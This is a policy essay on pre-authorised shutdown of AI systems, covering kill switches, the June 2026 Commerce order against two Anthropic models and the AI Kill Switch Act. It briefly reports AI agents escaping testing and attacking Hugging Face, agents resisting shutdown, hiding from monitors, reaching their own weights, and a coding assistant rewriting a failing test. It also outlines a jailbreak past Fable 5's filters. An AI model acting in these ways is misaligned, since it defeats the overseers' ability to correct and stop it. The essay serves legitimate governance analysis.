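# Pre-authorised irreversible interventions against AI systems: public law or internal doctrine

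## What it means to authorise an irreversible intervention in advance

An intervention against an AI system, such as switching it off, cutting it off from its users or deleting it, is pre-authorised when someone has decided before an emergency who may order it and under what conditions. Nobody then needs new permission during the emergency. Governments and AI companies are both writing such rules. In the US Congress, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act wants federal officials to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to the German broadcaster DW. Leading developers have published policies that commit them to safety measures once a model crosses a danger threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) proposes that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory.

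Whoever writes such a rule must choose between a public rule and internal doctrine. A legislature or government makes a public rule by or under published law, and people can debate it before it takes effect. Internal doctrine is a set of instructions that an agency or company writes for itself and can change on its own, whether or not it publishes them. The choice matters most when nobody can undo the intervention, because a successful appeal cannot bring back a deleted model or a dead patient.

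Deciding early mainly saves time in a crisis. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argues that leaders in a crisis should not have to negotiate from scratch, and recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" arrangements in advance. Its example is a US-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, which drafters had finished years before governments took it up. This argument does not favour secrecy, because a rule that a parliament passed two years ago is as ready for use as a secret one.

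### Pre-authorised, automatic, irreversible

The trigger is the condition that permits or causes the intervention. Often it only permits it, and an official who sees that the condition holds must still decide whether to intervene. In an automatic shutdown, the AI system shuts down without a fresh human decision. Every automatic shutdown is pre-authorised, since someone had to set the trigger, but many pre-authorised shutdowns still require a person to decide. A shutdown order is a legally binding instruction to a company to suspend or switch off an AI system. Officials may issue one under a rule they settled long before or under a power they have just stretched to cover the case.

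Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, matches the degree of automation to the danger. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that engineers put in place beforehand and design for quick reset, like trading halts or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Against an AI system that works to defeat its operators, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation, with people authorising each step, up to shutting down power infrastructure and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. Letting machines act alone is sensible where a mistake is easy to reverse, but the most drastic "circuit-breakers" include splitting up national networks and decoupling infrastructure across borders, which seem hard to reset quickly.

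"Irreversible" covers three separate losses, and a single shutdown can involve any of them without the others.

One irreversible loss is that of the system itself. If a model's weights (the stored numbers that make up the trained model) are lost, nobody can run it again, and its developer would have to train a new one that would not be quite the same. A system in operation also has a running state (half-finished tasks, working memory, logs) that can vanish even when the weights survive. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machinery, that cutting the power may corrupt the logs investigators need. Those logs may include evidence of whether the stop was justified.

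Another irreversible effect is the harm people suffer when a service they depend on stops. Chemical engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Heat and pressure build up in a running plant, and an abrupt halt can cause the toxic release the operator wanted to prevent. For that reason, Perez notes, American workplace-safety law lets a plant under a court-ordered stop wind down "in a safe and orderly manner". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the word "irreversible" for effects of this sort. It sets a two-day deadline for reporting incidents that cause "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure", according to Zhang and colleagues.

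Finally, some actions take effect before anyone can reconsider them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest research into extreme last resorts against an AI system that has spread across personal computers, including electromagnetic-pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. Nobody can call back such a weapon after firing it, even if better information arrives a minute later. An automatic shutdown is much milder, but it can also finish before anyone can countermand it.

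Shutting down an AI system can cause irreversible harm even if the system itself can be restarted. Suppose an AI system helps to balance a power grid by forecasting demand and adjusting batteries and generators to match it. An official suspects that an intruder has tampered with the system and orders it off. The model's weights are still on disk, and engineers can restart it that afternoon. If the grid's operators have a manual fallback and staff who have practised using it, the shutdown has little effect on anyone. If they have let the fallback lapse, supply and demand drift apart, protective equipment disconnects whole districts, and someone on a home ventilator dies.

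Perez describes a harsher scenario, in which a misaligned agent (one pursuing aims its operators did not intend) diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent is right, but the plants still stay down for days. Much therefore depends on what can replace them in the meantime, which whoever writes a trigger can find out beforehand. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), any workable plan requires knowing what to stop, who can authorise the stop, and which functions must continue by other means.

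### What a shutdown can reach

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that an organisation believes are contributing to an ongoing harm. Such switches can exist at many levels, from chips to networks to software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The intervention owner can block one network address or many, or disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, but broader action causes more collateral damage.

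The mildest layer is user access, where a provider can slow a customer's requests or suspend or close the account, and can easily restore access later. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, found four vendors with at least part of such a procedure. These restrictions work against a person misusing a commercial model, as long as that person cannot switch to another account or another company's model.

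Stopping a running model is hard once it acts as an agent. An agent is a model plus an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions, and the two usually run on different firms' servers. Perez explains how this complicates a shutdown. If the model's provider stops it from producing output, the program may still execute instructions it has already received. If the customer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. If someone shuts down the program's server, someone else can start the program elsewhere. None of these steps recalls a sent message or reverses a completed payment.

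An operator can cut a data centre's network connections or power. Barnett and colleagues think this is technically fairly straightforward if the dangerous system runs only in data centres, but it may well run in more than one. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, observes that modern applications are spread across cloud regions and outside suppliers, so closing one site may stop the work there and leave the rest running. Data centres also have backup systems to preserve workloads through an outage, as The Indian Express (2026) pointed out, so an emergency shutdown has to overcome equipment that engineers installed to prevent one. There is also a legal gap, as Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments and found none in force that covers the servers, chips or power supply.

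Of these measures, only deleting the stored weights is designed to be permanent for the system, and it works only if the holder has every copy. Once weights are public or stolen, the developer cannot disable the copies that others hold. Barnett and colleagues call preventing their use very challenging, and they doubt that anyone could shut down a system running across large numbers of personal computers. Deletion is a strange emergency measure after a leak because it would destroy the copy that defenders could study and leave the attackers' copy intact.

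Feldgoise and colleagues expect that if an agent escapes without its operator's knowledge, officials will need several broad switches at once and more coordination among the switches' owners. Whoever issues the order must know where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns the switch for it and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and by Perez's account OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. Even an official with full legal powers would not have known on the first day whom to order to do what. Advance authorisation saves only the time spent seeking permission, so officials would still have to work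 out what was going on before they could use it.

Perez has tried to measure how often permission is the obstacle to stopping an AI system. Of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, roughly 80% ended without anyone or anything stopping the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, cases of informational, economic and social harm mostly lacked a person with clear legal authority, while cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. This split is plausible but uncertain, because the two language models that did the first coding agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases.

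### A permanent remedy that comes after proceedings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has already required companies to delete AI models outside any emergency, because they built the models from data they had no right to use. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. It began in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. The FTC ordered the firm to delete the data and the work product derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations" (quoted by the law firm Locke Lord, 2024).

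The Everalbum case of 2021 shows the procedure. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and trained face-recognition models on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about whether face recognition was on by default and whether it deleted their content when they deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*. It then had ninety days to delete the affected models. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so. Mintz (2024) treats that report as proof that these orders do result in destroyed algorithms.

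Commissioners had previously voted to let violators keep such technology. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the change "an important course correction" in a statement that Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote. Orders against the weight-loss company WW and its Kurbo app, the education platform Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* gives the usual justification, that a business should not keep profiting from models it made with ill-gotten data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study, distinguishes deletion because of how a company got its data from deletion because of how it used its model. Only deletion for harmful use looks much like a safety measure.

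These orders are weak precedents for emergency action. The FTC made specific charges, the company could answer them, and the deadline was weeks or months away. Everalbum and Rite Aid also agreed to their terms, so neither case tested whether the agency could have forced deletion on a company that contested it. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that no copy survives, so the deletion may not be permanent. Perez notes that both orders rely on the company's own sworn statement.

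### From statute to secret instruction

The intermediate forms between an act of parliament and a secret memo differ in who can change the rule and who can read it, two questions that people tend to treat as one.

A legislature approves a statute, and anyone can read it. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a company to suspend or recall a system temporarily after a serious incident. Delegated legislation consists of detailed rules that a minister or agency makes under a power in a statute. A Korean act comes close to this by letting the science minister announce protective measures, including emergency shutdown, by public notice, though the minister can only recommend that companies adopt them. Anyone can also read a published policy, such as an AI company's safety framework, but it remains internal doctrine because the company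 can rewrite it alone. The least public form is an unpublished instruction, such as the June 2026 US government directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The government has never released the directive or stated its legal basis, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied an established trigger or devised one that week.

Many arrangements mix public law with internal doctrine. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. But Perez complains that the requirement includes no rule on who may order a halt or on what evidence. The Act leaves that decision largely to companies' own instructions. It is still better than most. Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain any binding stop requirement, and only three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation. Any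 triggers for the rest are probably in internal doctrine.

Perez compares stopping regimes by what the technology allows, who holds authority, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. That is a good test of whether a stop will work. To judge whether the rule behind it belongs in public law, one also has to know who agreed to it and who checks it afterwards, which leads to five questions for any case:

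1. **Who wrote the trigger?** It may be a legislature, a minister, an agency's own staff or the company that sells the system.
2. **Who saw it before anyone used it?** The most demanding answer is prior parliamentary scrutiny, in which an elected legislature debates and approves the rule before anyone can use it. Publication without a vote is weaker, and a confidential briefing weaker still.
3. **Who may act on it?** This means the person with legal authority and the owner of the switch, who are often different people, or nobody at all if the shutdown is automatic.
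4. **What can people undo afterwards?** The answer has to cover the system, those who relied on it, and the interval in which someone could still call the action off.
5. **Who reviews it?** After-use review is an examination by a court, legislature or independent body once the intervention has happened, and the reviewers need the trigger, the order and the logs to do it.

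## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department caused the worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models, although it had published no rule on when a model is dangerous enough to shut down. It used export-control law, normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. Bloomberg called the order the most significant US government intervention to date in an AI company's operations (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

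### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Officials worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, because anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's filters would have something close to Mythos 5.

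At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

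The order restricted access only for foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Over the following weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's engineers began meeting officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and mentioned a commitment to work with the government on protocols for future releases, but gave no details. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored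 access the next day.

### What export-control law covers

Journalists obtained copies of the unpublished letter, so its legal grounds are now known. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department restrict exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. These regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use such items. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's home country.

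BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these letters are fairly common but usually concern particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment, and often precede a public restriction. Just Security considers the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

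Lutnick cited two powers. One is a section of the 2018 Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

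It is unsettled whether either power covers a model that people use over the internet. A customer sends a prompt to a server and receives text back, but the weights stay on the server. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers what Commerce might claim to be controlling. The weights fit best because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users. The model's outputs might also qualify, because instructions for a cyberattack could be information needed to use a controlled item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never specified which outputs or controlled items he meant.

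That leaves access to the running model, where the department's own past guidance weighs against its authority. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access, and Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. This evidence is not decisive, because agencies do revise their readings of their own rules, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law.

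The order's geographical scope is harder to defend. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

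Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group seeking the release of the government's AI rules. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

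The letter explained how to apply for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* lays out how and when the bureau reviews and denies applications. But an applicant can only ask for permission under a restriction, not argue that the restriction was a mistake. It is also hard to see how the bureau could have licensed each foreign user of a consumer product.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. This worked, and Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion's request. But a company negotiating with the body that decides whether its main product may operate has a strong reason to concede more than a court would require.

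### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

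Anthropic agrees that Amazon researchers found a bypass, but largely disputes its importance. It says the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The model identified some vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock all of Fable 5's dangerous abilities.

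Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so its tests deserve some suspicion. But they are specific, and because they included other companies' models, outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat them. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to Commerce made a similar point. They accepted that Anthropic's models can find flaws and write working exploits, but said that other models can too, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

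The government has offered much less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI might have settled the question publicly, but only days before the order, White House officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

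The two sides also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. If Sacks is right, the company turned down a chance to avoid the order. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company that Friday, which would have left it hours at most. The same person said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is more convincing. Officials could still have acted in good faith, since they may have seen a frightening demonstration and had no quick way to tell how far it generalised.

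### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein calls the order a "global kill switch". He considers the legal authority plausible but objects that the government used a "standardless export letter", on contested facts and amid a personal feud, to switch off a commercial product. He argues that if the government wants to turn frontier models on and off as national-security assets, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

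The regulation's "unacceptable risk" of diversion could be called a standard, but it concerns who might obtain an item, not how severe a jailbreak must be or whether it matters that other models can do the same thing. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

This gap made it impossible to rule out a worse motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national-security blacklist. When the export order arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Even if officials acted for sound reasons, they could not prove it, because they had not published a criterion beforehand.

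In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, four House members from both parties asked what evidence Commerce had required, whether it had judged all models by the same test, what would lead it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. Perhaps their sharpest question was whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, which calls for an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences. His statement explains the usual practice for such letters, but not whether a letter can replace the statute's procedure for emerging technologies.

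### The government's best case

Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic said it reached hundreds of millions of people. Writing a new regulation with public consultation would have taken far too long. If the jailbreak had been universal, attackers would have had a powerful hacking tool for every day of delay. Officials could restore access within weeks if they had overreacted, but nobody could undo the harm from an exploit criminals had already used. Those stakes can make it reasonable to switch a model off before examining the evidence.

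Officials may also have relied on intelligence about foreign hackers that they could not disclose. And publishing a working jailbreak to justify the order would have taught people how to use it.

Congress had already granted the power in general terms. Legislators who authorise controls on "emerging" technologies know that they cannot list them in advance, so they leave the executive to identify the dangerous ones. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment shows that it poses unacceptable risks. He named cybersecurity as one of four such risks, and Commerce acted on a cybersecurity risk that an outside company had reported. But Amodei had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions,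 and there was little sign of such protection.

I find the argument from speed a strong defence of the immediate suspension, but it doesn't explain the missing criterion. Officials could have written one before June, since Anthropic had already warned publicly about Mythos-class hacking and kept an earlier model from wide release.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies sixty days to draw up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Developers would help the government decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term to be defined through a classified benchmarking process. They could then give officials up to 30 days of access before anyone else, and help choose "trusted partners" for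 early use.

The order creates no duty to take part, and a separate article in Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one without a basis in statute. But the Anthropic episode made taking part less voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI said it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of partners, and that this should not become the long-term default. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to government pressure. At the July hearing a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path.

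That answer is the best evidence for what critics call a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only, and an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare reached a similar conclusion. The label fits imperfectly, because a licensing statute would set out what a developer must do to get a licence. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Still, a developer has little freedom to decline to take part when it knows Commerce can withdraw its product within hours.

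The administration finished the framework by early August and told a handful of companies that it would not publish the document. Companies that were not briefed worried that they knew too little to decide whether to join, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

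Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records, which number 30 and total 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.

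Some of the grounds for refusal are odd. In August an unnamed White House official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified, but in October the government claimed the exemption for national-security secrets and warned of "grave damage" from disclosure. It also withheld the framework under an exemption that covers internal deliberation and legal advice, although officials had already briefed companies on it. For the legal authority, it identified only a draft executive order from 24 May, more than a week before Trump signed the final one, and withheld that too. A court may yet accept some of these claims. Until one rules, a developer outside the briefings has to guess what the government expects of it.

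### What a published rule would have changed

Congress had debated and passed the 2018 Act, so the order rested on public law. But no public rule linked that broad statute to one official's decision about one model. BIS could have made such a rule without new legislation. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau could have used a holding category on its public control list to set out the technical features that concern it, for all developers at once. Some members of Congress now want to go further and create an explicit shutdown power.

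Suppose BIS had published a rule in May saying that it would suspend a model after a jailbreak that gave users hacking abilities unavailable from other public tools. Amazon's report would still have prompted an investigation, but officials would have had to compare the jailbreak with those tools, as Anthropic did afterwards. If Anthropic's results are right, the jailbreak would not have met the condition for suspension, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale starts with a similar criterion, how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. It also covers how many kinds of attack the jailbreak enables, how easily people can weaponise it, and how easily they can find it.

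Consultation would probably also have exposed the nationality problem. Any large AI provider could have told BIS that it had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so a ban on foreigners would cut off everyone. BIS could then have written a narrower order. The eventual fix was an improved filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. An order restricting cybersecurity requests until that filter was ready would have left most of Fable 5's users unaffected. A more carefully considered rule might also have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the start. Lutnick exempted them only on 26 June, and Rozenshtein had warned that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed for the fix.

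Even under a published rule, someone would have had to assess the jailbreak quickly, perhaps from secret evidence. Simple thresholds are also easy to avoid. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that developers can stay under a numerical limit on computing power or improve a model cheaply after its main training. It recommends using any trigger as an initial screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and a power to update the criteria. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic could have stretched a published rule too, though others would have noticed more easily.

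All of this was recoverable because the order restricted access but left the weights intact. Customers lost nineteen days of use, and defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, but other Claude models were available in the meantime. The comparison with other models, the CAISI tests and the new filter all became public after the shutdown had begun. If Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to delete the weights that Friday evening, all three would have come too late to save the models.

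## The AI Kill Switch Act and other American shutdown bills

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government a shutdown power written specifically for AI systems, with a trigger that companies could read beforehand. The government had no such power in June. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It is far from becoming law; on 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The details are still worth examining because the drafters had to answer in public the questions that Commerce had settled in an unpublished letter.

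### Which companies and models

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses two monetary thresholds to define who must comply. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed using more than $100 million of computing power, valued at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that runs such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial services.

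The revenue test exempts start-ups, but read literally, it also exempts the maker of a new model until the following January at the earliest. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when Commerce acted, so it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. A court might treat a company's successive models as one "technology", which is probably what the drafters meant, and a few extra words in the bill would make that clear.

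The bill also leaves out open-weight models, as Lieu confirmed in a CNBC interview (reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them a difficult problem, because people can change a downloaded model however they want and its maker can no longer fix it.

Congress would set only the initial figures. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year thereafter, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, national-security capabilities, how companies release their weights, and anything else the Secretary finds relevant. This flexibility is sensible because prices and training methods change so fast, but it means a legislator who votes for the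 bill cannot know which companies it will cover in three years.

### What counts as an incident

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also determine which incidents count. The text does not go that far. It lets the agency redefine the companies and the technology, while Congress itself fixes the definition of a "covered incident", which is the trigger for an order. The incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and it must take one of four forms:

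1. **Resisting shutdown.** Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
2. **Serious harm.** Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. **Concealment.** The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. **Loss of control.** The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

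Because only the second form requires any minimum of harm, the government can act early, for example against a system that has disabled its monitor but not yet hurt anyone. The trigger is also very wide as a result. A coding assistant that quietly rewrites a failing test so that it passes is arguably concealing an action and pursuing an unintended goal. Presumably no Secretary would shut down a major model over that, but the Secretary could validly find that an incident had occurred, and only the requirement of a proportionate response would then bar a shutdown. After the June order, it is reasonable to worry that an official who dislikes a particular company might use this power against it.

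In another respect, the trigger is narrower than the bill's sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". In October Lieu said that someone must be able to switch off a system that turns out to have unexpected capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. But the Secretary may issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so a dangerous capability alone is not enough.

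Lieu has cited the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a reason for the bill. In June, however, officials feared what people might do with a jailbroken model. On the public record, neither model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own, so the Act would not have authorised the June order. It would not have prevented the order either, because it leaves Commerce's export-control powers unchanged.

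### The switch and the order

CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to stop the model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The gentler measures are less certain. CISA must "consider" requiring a graduated set of responses, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA could still leave out the graduated responses, including the backup, which is probably the most valuable one for a hospital or a grid operator. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and the shutdown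 standards that CISA must publish within 180 days are voluntary.

The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and then "may" order the company to act, but does not have to. The company's own staff carry out the order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch of its own.

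The action must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. This standard leaves out the harm that the shutdown may cause. If a model used in thousands of hospitals starts to evade its monitors, a complete shutdown may be proportionate to the incident and still kill patients. The drafters told CISA to consider this danger when writing the rules, but they did not tell the Secretary to weigh it when issuing an order, even though the Secretary would by then know which services were at risk.

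The bill handles the system itself much better. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means. The duty to preserve applies to every order, so a Secretary probably could not lawfully demand deletion. After a mistaken order, engineers could restart the model and investigators would still have its records.

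A company that breaks the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. Either penalty would require prior notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model. The higher penalty would be more than fourteen times that amount, though the largest developers could bear it more easily.

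If a company refused outright, CISA could ask the Attorney General to go to court. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that the courts are the realistic route when a firm will not act voluntarily, and that cutting power from the grid is at best a weak backstop. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies only partly to the Kill Switch Act, which would make companies build the switch but has no plan for what to do if it fails.

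### What a company could do about an order

A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused.

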